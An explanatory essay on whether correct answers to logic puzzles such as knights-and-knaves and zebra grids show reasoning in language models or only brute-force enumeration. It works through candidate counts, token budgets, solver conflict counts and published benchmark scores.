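# Brute-force solving of logic puzzles as a problem for testing reasoning in language models

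## Two ways to solve a logic puzzle, and what a correct answer shows

A deductive logic puzzle, such as Sudoku, leaves out some facts about a small situation and gives enough clues to work them out. Researchers often give these puzzles to language models (AI systems that read and write text) and count the correct answers to measure how well the models reason. But many of the puzzles have so few possible answers that a model can try them all and keep the one that fits, without deducing anything. A correct answer found this way is much weaker evidence of reasoning than it appears to be.

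Knights and knaves puzzles show the problem in its simplest form. They are set on an island with two types of inhabitant: knights, who make only true statements, and knaves, who make only false ones. A few islanders make statements, mostly about one another, and the solver has to work out who is which. The logician Raymond Smullyan filled much of his 1978 book *What Is the Name of This Book?* with them. Mondorf and Plank (2024) note in *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* that puzzles of this kind had appeared under other names by 1953. Their test for language models, TruthQuest, has 2,400 puzzles with three to six islanders each.

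Such puzzles are practical for test builders because a program can mark the answers. *ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026) is a collection of 128 problems for testing whether AI systems can turn plain English into logic programs. Each problem comes with a short script that checks a proposed solution against the clues, so any solution that fits gets credit and nobody has to compare wording. The puzzles also require hardly any outside knowledge. When Mondorf and Plank replaced "knight" and "knave" with the made-up words "jabba" and "tette", the models they tested scored about the same.

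New puzzles are also easy to generate, which matters because a model may have seen old ones in training. For TruthQuest, Mondorf and Plank drew a random statement for each islander, computed every solution, and kept the puzzle only if it had exactly one. For many of his harder problems, Szeider fixed a solution first and then wrote clues to fit it, because confirming that clues admit a known solution is much easier than finding a solution to arbitrary clues.

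### One puzzle, solved twice

One of the easy problems in ASP-Bench has three islanders. Alice says that Bob is a knave. Bob says that Alice and Charlie are the same type. Charlie says that Alice is a knight.

A candidate is a complete assignment that might be the solution, here a type for each islander. Two types and three islanders give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 candidates, which together form the candidate space. Brute force, or enumeration, means checking candidates one by one until one satisfies every clue. Each check is a mechanical test of whether every knight's statement is true and every knave's is false. The table gives the first failure in each row.

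| Row | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | knight | knight | knight | Alice, a knight, would be lying |
| 2 | knight | knight | knave | Alice, a knight, would be lying |
| 3 | knight | knave | knight | Bob, a knave, would be telling the truth |
| 4 | knight | knave | knave | Charlie, a knave, would be telling the truth |
| 5 | knave | knight | knight | Bob, a knight, would be lying |
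| 6 | knave | knight | knave | Every clue holds |
| 7 | knave | knave | knight | Alice, a knave, would be telling the truth |
| 8 | knave | knave | knave | Alice, a knave, would be telling the truth |

So Bob is a knight and the other two are knaves. A solver can fill in this table without noticing how one clue bears on another.

Deduction means deriving facts that the clues force, without trying out whole candidates. It takes four steps here:

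1. Charlie says that Alice is a knight. If Charlie is truthful, she is a knight like him; if he is lying, she is a knave like him. Either way the two match.
2. That is exactly what Bob said, so Bob is truthful and therefore a knight.
3. Alice called Bob a knave. She was lying, so she is a knave.
4. Charlie matches Alice, so he is a knave as well.

With three islanders, making eight quick checks takes about as much effort as reasoning through four steps. This changes if 17 more islanders join, each vouching for the one before. The fourth says that Charlie is a knight, the fifth says that the fourth is a knight, and so on up to the twentieth. Each new islander doubles the number of rows to check, bringing the total to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. In the same order as above, the row that fits is number 786,432. The deduction grows by only 17 steps. Step 1 already established that anyone who vouches for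 a person is of that person's type, so the fourth islander is a knave like Charlie, the fifth is a knave like the fourth, and so on. After 21 steps in all, we know that Bob is the only knight of the twenty.

### Between the extremes

Most actual solving, by people or by machines, falls somewhere between the full table and the four clean steps.

Guess and check starts from one plausible candidate and repairs it. A solver might first guess that Alice, Bob and Charlie are all knights. Alice would then be lying, so the solver makes her a knave. Now Bob would be lying about Alice and Charlie being alike, so the solver makes Charlie a knave, and this third candidate fits. This solver was lucky, because one who responded to the first failure by changing Bob instead would find that Bob, now a knave, is telling the truth, change him back, and return to the first guess.

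Pruning is more systematic and uses a clue to discard many candidates at once. Alice's statement means that she and Bob are of different types, which removes four of the eight rows. A search with pruning builds up an assignment one islander at a time and drops it as soon as a clue fails. It considers 2 possibilities for Alice, then 4 for Alice and Bob together (of which 2 survive), then 4 for all three islanders (of which 1 survives). With three islanders, pruning therefore considers 10 possibilities, more than the 8 rows of the full table. With twenty islanders, each of the 17 additional islanders adds 2 possibilities, for a total of 44, while the full table has more than a million rows.

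In a case split, the solver supposes that something is true, follows the consequences, and rejects the supposition if they contradict a clue. If Alice is a knight, then Bob is a knave, as she says, so his statement is false and Charlie differs from Alice, which makes Charlie a knave. But Charlie said that Alice is a knight, which would be true, and knaves make only false statements. So Alice is a knave, and the rest follows directly. On the island of twenty, rejecting that one supposition eliminates 524,288 candidates.

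There is no sharp line between a case split and direct deduction. Step 1 above was a case split on whether Charlie was telling the truth. It looks like a rule only because it is short and practised solvers no longer think about it.

For someone building a test, the important difference among these methods is how the work grows with the puzzle. Full enumeration doubles with each islander. On this particular chain of vouching islanders, pruned search, case splits and deduction all grow by a small fixed amount, so making the chain longer would expose a model that fills in the whole table and would not separate a model that prunes from one that deduces. (Other clues are less kind to pruning. If a statement concerns all twenty islanders at once, a search that assigns them in turn cannot test it until the end.)

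### What a correct answer is evidence for

When a model solves a puzzle, the correct answer is evidence of deduction only to the extent that a model that enumerates would have failed. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the chance of a correct answer from a model that deduces, divided by the chance of a correct answer from a model that enumerates. After a correct answer, the test builder multiplies the prior odds of deduction over enumeration by this ratio.

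Suppose a deducing model solves a three-islander puzzle 97% of the time and an enumerating model solves it 95% of the time. A correct answer is then 0.97 / 0.95, or about 1.02, times as likely from the deducing model. A builder who began at even odds would now be only 50.5% confident that the model deduces. On a puzzle too large to enumerate, suppose the figures are 90% and 5%. The ratio is 18, so even odds become 18 to 1, or about 95%. The second puzzle gives far better evidence even though the deducing model does worse on it, because the enumerating model nearly always fails it.

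In principle, the builder could set more small puzzles instead, but would need nearly 600 on average to match one large one. If the results are independent, the ratios multiply, and 139 correct answers in a row would reach the same factor of 18. But a model that deduces with 97% success will get about four of those 139 wrong, and each wrong answer multiplies the odds by 0.6 (3% divided by 5%). The estimate of 600 also assumes that the builder knows both success rates to within a percentage point or so, and nobody does. If the enumerating model's true rate is also 97%, no number of small puzzles will help.

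A correct answer is still evidence against other explanations, such as guessing. Someone who guesses the types of three islanders at random is right one time in eight, so the ratio against guessing is 97% to 12.5%, or nearly 8, from a single puzzle. Mondorf and Plank report the guessing baseline in their results: 13% with three islanders, 6% with four, 3% with five and 2% with six. A flawless enumerator would have scored 100% at every size, since even six islanders allow only 64 candidates. A model's score of 90% beside a baseline of 2% would therefore rule out luck but not enumeration, though a reader may well think it rules out everything except reasoning.

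### Is checking every case not reasoning too?

Checking every case, known as proof by exhaustion, is a valid method of proof with a long history, and the eight-row table does prove that Bob is the only knight. The method also fits ordinary definitions of reasoning. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus describes the basic procedure of reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another, and ruling out rows one by one does that.

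The objection is correct, with one qualification. A solver who stops at row 6 has shown that this candidate fits the clues but, with rows 7 and 8 unchecked, not that the clues force it. Stopping early is safe only because the puzzle is guaranteed to have exactly one solution, as is every puzzle in TruthQuest. A model can therefore get full marks there without proving that the clues force its answer.

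A model that does fill in all eight rows has reasoned, but the argument about evidence still holds, because it depends on the two methods giving the same result on small puzzles and different results on large ones. People who disagree about what counts as reasoning can still agree about which model will solve a puzzle with sixty islanders.

A related complaint is that human solvers make and reject suppositions all the time, so it would be unfair to fault a model for doing the same. Mondorf and Plank chose knights and knaves because the puzzles call for supposition, which they connect with planning and everyday reasoning, citing work by the psychologists Ruth Byrne and Simon Handley. Their worked example has three characters. Greeny says that Pinky is a knave, Bluey says "I am a knight", and Pinky says that Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave. If Pinky is telling the truth, then Greeny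 is a knight, so Greeny's statement that Pinky is a knave must be true. This contradicts the supposition, so Pinky is a knave and Greeny, who said so, is a knight. Since Pinky's statement is false, Bluey must be a knight too.

This is a case split, which is very different from brute force because it removes half the candidates without settling anything about Bluey. The difference depends on how much the solver infers between suppositions. Someone who supposes types for Pinky, Greeny and Bluey before consulting the clues is filling in the eight-row table, whatever words they use. So the word "suppose" in a model's written solution is not evidence of brute force, and a builder who treats it as such will penalize the skill that TruthQuest was designed to measure.

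### Puzzles for which nobody knows a fast method

Some families of puzzle are NP-complete, which can seem to justify brute force. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, however long they take to find. "Quick" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³, whereas the number of steps in enumeration doubles with each new item. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which is easy for a computer, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every set of 300.

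A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be rewritten as a case of it without growing too much. Tens of thousands of problems have this property, and a quick method for any one of them would give a quick method for all. No one knows whether such a method exists, which is the P versus NP question.

Every knights and knaves puzzle can be written as a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. Mondorf and Plank write a whole puzzle as one formula. Each islander contributes a part of the form $P \Leftrightarrow Q$, where $P$ means that this islander is a knight, $Q$ is what the islander says, and the double arrow means that the two are true together or false together. The formula is true only if every part is true. The reverse also holds if islanders may say anything they like. Any formula can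 be turned into a puzzle by letting each variable mean that a particular islander is a knight. Each of these islanders says "I am a knight", which gives the solver no information because both types would say it. One more islander says "I am a knave, or the formula is true". A knave could not say this, because it would be true, so the speaker is a knight and the formula has to hold. A method that can solve every such puzzle can therefore solve satisfiability, which is NP-complete.

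The puzzle about Alice, Bob and Charlie is of a much easier kind. Every statement in it amounts to "these two are alike" or "these two differ", or in Bob's case to a claim about whether the number of knaves among three people is odd or even. School algebra with odd and even numbers solves any puzzle of that kind in roughly n³ steps for n islanders, or about 8,000 steps for twenty. A builder therefore needs to look at the kinds of statement in a knights-and-knaves puzzle to judge how hard it is.

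Searching doesn't have to mean going through every row, which weakens the objection that nobody should blame a model for searching in the NP-complete families because everybody has to. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) contrasts exhaustive search, which takes up to 2ⁿ steps for n true-or-false variables, with a 1985 branching method for 3-SAT, the standard version of satisfiability in which each clause involves at most three variables. Even for the worst possible formula, the branching method needs at most about 1.618ⁿ steps, multiplied by the length of the formula. For twenty variables, 1.618ⁿ is around 15,000, while 2ⁿ is over a million.

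Typical formulas are far easier than the worst ones. When a modern solver, a program that finds assignments satisfying a set of logical constraints, reaches a contradiction, it works out the cause and records it so that it never repeats the same failed combination. Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that people now rarely meet a problem they can't solve unless they go looking for one. NP-completeness describes how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with their size, so it can't be used to judge how hard a particular puzzle with six islanders and one solution is.

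Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis in 1999. It held that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above zero (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis in puzzles*, Siggy (2026) paraphrases it, admittedly inexactly, as "Some puzzles require brute force to solve." In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic proved the hypothesis false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method in which the exponent grows more slowly than n.

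The refutation changes nothing for anyone with an actual puzzle to solve. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that its algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers already in use. A quick general method also still looks unlikely. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) gives a 96% probability that none exists. He had lowered his estimate from 97% to 95% at the refutation, then raised it by a point when AI models proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture in November.

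Some puzzles may still be solvable only by heavy search. Solving one shows skill at searching, which may be well worth testing, but the builder should then describe the test as a test of search.

### Reading the clues and keeping track

A model that solves a puzzle by brute force still has to understand each clue, apply it correctly to every row, and keep its place. In 2024 this was a serious obstacle. Mondorf and Plank tested six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral families on three-islander puzzles. Without worked examples, the models scored between 7% and 32%, compared with 13% for guessing. With eight rows to check, any model that could apply the clues reliably would have come close to 100%. The errors are consistent with difficulty applying the clues. Llama 3 8B often mishandled the concepts of truth-telling and lying, while the larger Llama 3 70B mostly made mistakes in working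 out what follows when a statement is false.

Those failures were more informative than successes on the same puzzles. A model that fails with eight candidates can neither deduce the answer nor find it by checking each candidate, so small puzzles are good for finding models that cannot read the clues.

(Clues can catch people out as well. When Mondorf and Plank write the Pinky example as a formula, Bluey's "I am a knight" becomes the flat assertion that Bluey *is* a knight, though a knave would have said the same. The other two clues happen to force the same answer, so no harm results.)

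A correct answer is evidence of careful reading, which is a real ability. Szeider's experiment shows that this ability can be separated from deduction. He gave an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 access to a solver. The agent translated each problem into a logic program, and the solver found the answer. For Alice, Bob and Charlie, one line of such a program generates every way of choosing the knights, and eight constraints rule out the combinations that contradict a statement. The agent solved all 128 problems in every run. To do that, it had to understand every clue, but it could leave the deduction to the solver.

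### The inference that fails

Builders test models on small puzzles, such as one with three islanders, because they hope the scores will carry over to larger problems that have too many candidate solutions to list, such as a timetable with hundreds of constraints or a long chain of conditions in a contract. A puzzle with sixty islanders has more than 10¹⁸ candidates, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 37 years to check them all. If the islanders beyond the first three all vouch for their neighbours, deduction solves the puzzle in 61 steps.

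Small error rates widen the gap further. This example assumes, again with invented figures, that a model errs in one step out of a thousand, whichever method it uses, and that any error spoils the answer. With three islanders, enumeration would succeed 99.2% of the time and deduction 99.6%, a difference too small for a test of reasonable length to detect. With twenty, deduction would still succeed about 98% of the time and pruned search, with its 44 partial assignments, about 96%. Enumeration over a million rows would produce around a thousand errors, so it would almost never succeed, even with unlimited time.

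A correct answer on a small puzzle doesn't show whether a model will solve bigger ones. A model may enumerate eight rows because they are quick to check, yet deduce well when it has to. Some models can clearly do more than enumerate. An internal Claude model at Anthropic found the core of the new 3-SAT algorithm with no human input, and nobody finds an algorithm like that by checking a list of candidates. But that is evidence about one research model, from a problem that enumeration could not have solved. For any other model, the builder needs a puzzle on which enumeration would have failed.

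## Calculating whether brute force is within reach

A test builder can work out whether brute force is feasible on a puzzle before giving the puzzle to any model. The builder multiplies the number of candidates by the number of tokens (the units of text, roughly short words, that a model reads and writes) needed to check one, then compares the total with the number of tokens the model may use. This total is for the crudest search, which checks every candidate in full. Slightly smarter searches can use far fewer tokens.

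### Counting the candidates

The number of candidate solutions depends only on the puzzle's format, not on its clues. A knights and knaves puzzle with N islanders has $2^N$ candidates. So does a grid with N blank cells in Binario, a puzzle in which the solver fills each blank cell with a zero or a one.

Logic grid puzzles need a different formula. In the best known, the zebra puzzle, five neighbours of different nationalities live in five houses, each with its own colour, pet, drink and brand of cigarette, and the solver has to say who owns the zebra. In general there are N houses and M attributes, and each value of an attribute belongs to exactly one house. Three names can go into three houses in 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, and each further attribute multiplies the total by 6. A grid of N houses and M attributes therefore has $(N!)^M$ candidates, which is 216 for three houses and three attributes,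 1,296 for three houses and four attributes, and about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for five of each.

The exponent causes confusion because papers count categories differently. *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (2025) gives the number of candidates as $(n!)^{m-1}$ for m categories of n things each, while *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 grid puzzles, gives it as $(N!)^M$. Matching four dogs with four owners and four houses involves three categories but only two independent matchings, so there are 24² = 576 candidates. Both formulas give this total, because Lin and colleagues leave the houses out of M and count only two attributes. A builder who reads "3 × 4" in someone else's work needs to know which convention applies, because it means (4!)² = 576 candidates under the first and (3!)⁴ = 1,296 under the second.

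Counts also depend on how many of the rules they include. *HardcoreLogic* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of over 5,000 puzzles from ten games. It counts Sudoku candidates as $M^N$, where M is the size of the grid and N the number of blank cells. This count includes grids that repeat a digit within a row, which the rules forbid. By this formula, the median ordinary Sudoku in its comparison set has 9²⁶, or 6.5 × 10²⁴, candidates. It therefore has 26 blanks and 55 of its 81 digits already in place, which most people who do Sudoku would call easy. Counting the three-house grid cell by cell would give 3⁹ = 19,683 candidates instead of 216. The smaller count is better to use, since no sensible search would put the same person in two houses.

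### Counting the possible answers

A five-house puzzle that asks only who owns the zebra has 25 billion candidate grids but only five possible answers, each covering about five billion grids. A blind guess is right one time in five, and a model can name the right owner with much of the grid wrong. It can also assume that each resident in turn is the owner and look for contradictions, which means checking five cases without enumerating the grids.

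ZebraLogic avoids this by asking for the whole grid and giving credit only if every cell is right, so the two spaces are the same size. (An earlier write-up of the benchmark, Hugging Face's *ZebraLogic*, separates easy puzzles from hard ones by the chance of guessing the grid.) Lin and colleagues also report the share of individual cells a model fills correctly, which is a more forgiving measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 54.3% of the cells right but only 36.2% of the puzzles.

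### Pricing the check

Suppose a model uses 40 tokens on each candidate for a three-house grid: 10 to write it in shorthand and 5 to test it against each of six clues. A builder can measure the actual figure by asking a model to check a short list of candidates and counting the tokens it writes. The token budget in this example is 32,768, which is what Liang and colleagues allowed open-weight models for reasoning.

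| Puzzle | Candidates | Tokens at 40 each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 islanders | 64 | 2,560 |
| 3 houses, 3 attributes | 216 | 8,640 |
| 9 islanders | 512 | 20,480 |
| 10 islanders | 1,024 | 40,960 |
| 3 houses, 4 attributes | 1,296 | 51,840 |
| 4 houses, 3 attributes | 13,824 | 552,960 |
| 5 houses, 5 attributes | about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | about 10¹² |

The budget covers at most 819 candidates. Checking every candidate for the three-by-three grid takes about a quarter of it, while the grid with a fourth attribute seems to require comfortably more than the budget allows.

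It isn't, because a model need not test every candidate against every clue. The worked example in ZebraLogic shows how much this saves. Eric, Peter and Arnold live in three houses in a row. They drink milk, water and tea, and their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening, in some order. There are six clues:

1. Arnold does not live in the first house.
2. Eric is the milk drinker.
3. The photographer does not live in the first house.
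4. The cook lives immediately to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold is the water drinker.
6. The milk drinker does not live in the second house.

Clue 1 rules out 72 of the 216 candidates, and a model that drops them immediately never tests them against the other five clues. Clue 2 cuts the remaining 144 to 48, clue 3 leaves 32, clue 4 leaves 6, clue 5 leaves 3, and clue 6 leaves the solution. The model makes 216 + 144 + 48 + 32 + 6 + 3 = 449 tests instead of 6 × 216 = 1,296, and uses 4,405 tokens instead of 8,640. Taking the clues in a better order (4, 2, 5, 6, 1, 3) reduces this to 294 tests and 3,630 tokens. The model can't use fewer than 3,240 tokens, because it has to write down every candidate and test it at least once.

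At the original clue order's average of about 20 tokens per candidate, checking the larger grid's 1,296 candidates would take roughly 26,400 tokens, which fits the budget. This estimate is a little low, because a fourth attribute makes each candidate longer and usually adds clues. A model that knows there is only one solution can also stop when it finds it, on average about halfway through the list. Together, the lower average and early stopping raise the limit from 819 candidates to about 3,200. A builder who wants a margin of safety should therefore treat anything up to four times the simple limit as reachable.

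Doubling or halving the assumed number of tokens per candidate changes the result only for puzzles near the limit of what brute force can solve, because the number of candidates grows quickly with puzzle size. Adding a fifth attribute to a three-house grid, for example, multiplies the candidates by six. A larger token budget raises the limit by a few sizes. With a million tokens at 40 per candidate, a model could check 25,000 candidates, enough for four houses and three attributes but not for four of each, which has 331,776.

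Models also tend to use far fewer tokens than their limit allows. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *HyperLogic*, a benchmark of logic problems in Chinese, measured how much seven recent models wrote while reasoning about 195 problems. The medians ranged from 15,200 tokens for Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro to 52,700 for GLM-5.3. At 40 tokens per candidate, that is enough to check between 380 and about 1,300 candidates. Checking all 216 candidates of a three-by-three grid would take about 8,600 tokens, which is less than the median for any of these models.

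### Why the raw count misleads

The three-house puzzle has 216 candidates, but solving it doesn't require checking any of them. Each step below is a deduction from the clues, followed by the number of candidates left.

1. Somebody lives to the left of the milk drinker (clue 4), so milk is not in house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2, which leaves house 3. (72)
2. Eric drinks the milk, so he lives in house 3. (24)
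3. The cook lives immediately to his left, in house 2. (8)
4. The photographer is not in house 1, and the cook has house 2, so the photographer is in house 3 and the gardener in house 1. (4)
5. Arnold is not in house 1, and Eric has house 3, so Arnold is in house 2 and Peter in house 1. (2)
6. Arnold drinks water, which leaves tea for Peter. (1)

This solution involves no suppositions or backtracking. Even at 40 tokens a step, it takes 240 tokens, compared with 8,640 for the full enumeration.

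A search with pruning falls in between. Suppose a model tries the six ways of placing the drinks and keeps the two with milk in house 3. It combines each of these with the six ways of placing the names, and only one of the twelve combinations satisfies clues 1, 2 and 5. It then tries the six ways of placing the hobbies, and one fits. The model has checked 24 partial or complete assignments. If it overlooks that clue 4 rules out milk in house 1, it checks 48. This is roughly how deduction and search combine in practice, with one small inference halving the work.

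A puzzle's nominal size is the number of candidates, and its pruned size is the number of assignments a search with pruning has to consider. Here they are 216 and 24. For the earlier island of twenty, the nominal size is over a million and the pruned size is 44. A formula gives the nominal size, but the pruned size depends on the clues and on the order in which the search assigns values. The practical way to find it is to write a short search program, run it with several orders and take the smallest total.

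Brute force is within reach for any puzzle with a small nominal size. When the nominal size is large, plain enumeration is out of reach, but the builder still has to estimate how much computation a search with pruning would take.

### Counting a solver's dead ends

Lin and colleagues use a second measure of difficulty that does take the clues into account. They give each puzzle to Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft Research. Z3 settles whatever follows directly from the constraints. When nothing more follows, it makes a choice and works out the consequences. If these contradict a constraint, Z3 records a conflict and backs up, so the number of conflicts is roughly the number of dead ends. They average this number over 32 runs per puzzle.

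Zero conflicts means the solver never had to back up. Lin and colleagues say that simple forward chaining, in which each established fact leads to the next, is typically enough for such puzzles. The six steps above are an example. But a solver can also avoid conflicts through lucky guesses, which is one reason to average over many runs. Liang and colleagues also record the number of choices. If both counts are zero, the solver did not guess.

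The conflict count is most useful alongside the candidate count. A puzzle with ten billion candidates and no conflicts is infeasible to enumerate but easy for a model that follows the clues. Enumeration may be the sensible choice when there are only 200 candidates and many conflicts. The conflict count is an imperfect measure because it depends on how the puzzle is encoded for the solver and on what that solver can infer without guessing. It also differs from proof depth, the number of clues that must be combined to establish a claim.

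### What ZebraLogic found

To make a puzzle, Lin and colleagues' program draws a random solution and lists every true clue about it, using about nine types of clue, such as "the tea drinker lives in house 3" or "one house lies between A and B". It then removes clues at random, using a solver to check after each removal that the puzzle still has only one solution, and stops when every remaining clue is needed to rule out other solutions. It tries to remove the simplest types more often, so the remaining clues tend to be less direct. The median puzzle keeps nine clues.

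The benchmark has 40 puzzles in each of 25 sizes, from two houses and two attributes to six of each. Lin and colleagues sort the sizes into four groups by number of candidates and count a puzzle as solved only if the whole grid is right. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Group | Candidates | Puzzles | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | under 10³ | 320 | 97.2 | 98.4 | 84.7 | 81.3 |
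| Medium | 10³ to 10⁶ | 280 | 92.1 | 95.7 | 28.9 | 22.5 |
| Large | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 200 | 78.0 | 73.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| X-Large | over 10¹⁰ | 200 | 42.5 | 28.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| All | | 1,000 | 81.0 | 78.7 | 36.2 | 32.6 |

Unlike the other two models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early reasoning models, trained to write at length before answering. o1 also had a small advantage because Lin and colleagues ran it three times and kept the best result. The biggest Small puzzle has 576 candidates, so by the calculation above, a model with 32,768 tokens could brute-force every puzzle in that group, which makes up nearly a third of the benchmark.

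Lin and colleagues also tried giving a model many attempts. GPT-4o solved 31.7% of the puzzles with one attempt each. With 128 attempts per puzzle, it solved 69.1% at least once, a measure known as pass@128. The figure rose from 19.6% to 92.9% in the Medium group, from 2.5% to 49.0% in the Large group, and from 0.5% to 7.0% in the X-Large group. Luck can't explain these gains, since 128 random guesses would solve even the smallest Medium grid less than 10% of the time. GPT-4o was evidently producing good guesses, but it couldn't reliably tell which was right. Choosing among 32 attempts by majority vote raised the score to only 38.0%. In pass@128, the model guesses and the grader checks, so the measure overstates what the model can do alone.

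Longer reasoning before answering helped much more. GPT-4o averaged 544 reasoning tokens per puzzle, while o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, averaged 5,346 and solved 71.4% of the puzzles. Its reasoning grew with puzzle difficulty, at about 400 tokens per Z3 conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts. The growth levelled off above 30 conflicts, where Lin and colleagues suggest o1-preview may have reached the limit of its reasoning capacity. It also wrote more on the puzzles it got wrong than on those it solved.

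These figures rule out plain enumeration as an explanation for success on the hardest puzzles. At 400 tokens per conflict, 30 conflicts take about 12,000 tokens, which is enough to check 300 candidates at 40 tokens each. o1-preview solved 17.0% of the X-Large puzzles, which have at least ten billion candidates. A model may check some candidates without writing them down, but not ten billion. A search with good pruning is still possible, since the number of tokens it needs depends on the size of the search space after pruning.

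### Scores since then

Lin and colleagues called the decline in accuracy the "curse of complexity" and took it as a sign of inherent limits in the models of the time. Newer models no longer show those limits at these puzzle sizes. Zhang and colleagues ran three of them on 200 ZebraLogic puzzles at maximum reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all of the puzzles, GLM-5.3 solved 99.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 98.5%. If the 200 were chosen at random, about 40 would be X-Large, so the models can have failed very few puzzles even of that size.

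The same three models scored between 99.5% and 100% on TruthQuest, the knights and knaves test. These scores are similar to their ZebraLogic scores but are much weaker evidence of reasoning, because an enumerator could get full marks on TruthQuest with at most 2,560 tokens a puzzle but would fail most ZebraLogic puzzles above the Small group.

The benchmark's official leaderboard is a poor guide to current ability. Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) report in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* that its top entry in June 2026 was still o3-mini, with 91.7%. They reached 97.9% by having a 24-billion-parameter model translate the clues for a solver, which then deduced the answers. They also built 400 larger puzzles, the largest of which had eight houses and ten attributes, giving about 10⁴⁶ candidate solutions. Without a solver, none of the small open-weight models they tested solved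 more than 1.25% of these puzzles. They did not test the models that now solve nearly all of ZebraLogic.

The results on the original puzzles are more useful here because each model had a limit of 4,096 tokens, enough for 102 candidates at 40 tokens each. Within this limit, the instruction-following version of Qwen3-30B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, solved 95.7% of the Medium puzzles. The smallest Medium puzzles have 1,296 candidates, which would leave about three tokens for each, and six of the seven Medium sizes have at least 7,776. Qwen3-30B was therefore not solving these puzzles by going through the list of candidates.

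### Why falling accuracy fits both explanations

A model's accuracy can fall on larger grids much as an enumerator's would, even if the model isn't using brute force. An enumerator that rejects candidates early and has 32,768 tokens would solve all the Small puzzles, the 40 Medium puzzles with three houses and four attributes (14% of the group), and nothing above that. GPT-4o's scores on the four groups were close to this, at 80.0%, 19.6%, 2.5% and 0.5%. But it wrote an average of only 544 tokens per puzzle, enough for about 14 candidates, so it can't have been working through them this way.

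A model that solves puzzles by deduction will also lose accuracy as grids grow, because larger grids need longer chains of inference, with more clues to track and more chances for error. Lin and colleagues plotted both measures against the numbers of houses and attributes and found that larger grids also produce more Z3 conflicts. Since enumeration and deduction both get harder as the grid grows, we can't tell from accuracy by grid size which one a model is using.

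A sudden drop in accuracy as puzzles get harder doesn't show that a model isn't reasoning. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models on nine puzzles of adjustable difficulty. They expected accuracy to fall gradually if models were reasoning and suddenly if they were matching patterns, so they took the sudden collapses they saw as evidence of brittle shortcuts. Their own analysis of the Tower of Hanoi weakens that inference. In that puzzle the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, and n disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If each move is right with probability p, the chance of a perfect solution is p raised to that number. Occasional slips alone can therefore cause a sudden collapse. A model that knows exactly what to do but slips once in a thousand moves would succeed 88% of the time with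 seven disks, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve.

Accuracy sometimes falls on larger puzzles because of the token limit. In Skaisgiris and colleagues' tests, the version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason at length solved 21.4% of the Medium puzzles and none of the Large ones, far below the instruction-following version. The limit of 4,096 tokens seems a likelier cause than the one they suggest, which is that long reasoning led the model to dwell on irrelevant details. When the same model only had to translate puzzles for their solver, with no chance to correct itself, it got 30.2% of ZebraLogic puzzles right under that limit and 54.5% of the much larger new puzzles right with about 30,000 tokens. A test builder who plots accuracy against puzzle size should also report how many answers hit the token limit.

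Changing the clues while leaving the grid alone is more informative. Liang and colleagues made grid puzzles harder by loosening the clues, for instance by saying that the dog lives somewhere to the right of the football fan instead of right next door. They also added new types of clue, such as "if this, then that". The number of candidates did not grow, but the number of Z3 conflicts did, and the accuracy of open-weight models fell by about 34 percentage points. An enumerator that tests every clue would hardly notice the change, and one that rejects candidates early would pay at most about twice as much. The models must have been relying on tight clues, which both pruning and deduction do. (Some of the loss may be due to misreading the new types of clue.)

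In Binario, Liang and colleagues instead enlarged the puzzles, taking the median puzzle from 64 candidates to about 10¹⁴. They estimate that this lowered accuracy by 74 points, the largest effect they found in any game. The loss of brute force could explain the drop, since 64 candidates are trivial to check and 10¹⁴ are impossible. But the larger puzzles are also much harder to solve by pure deduction, because the typical one has about 47 blank cells instead of six.

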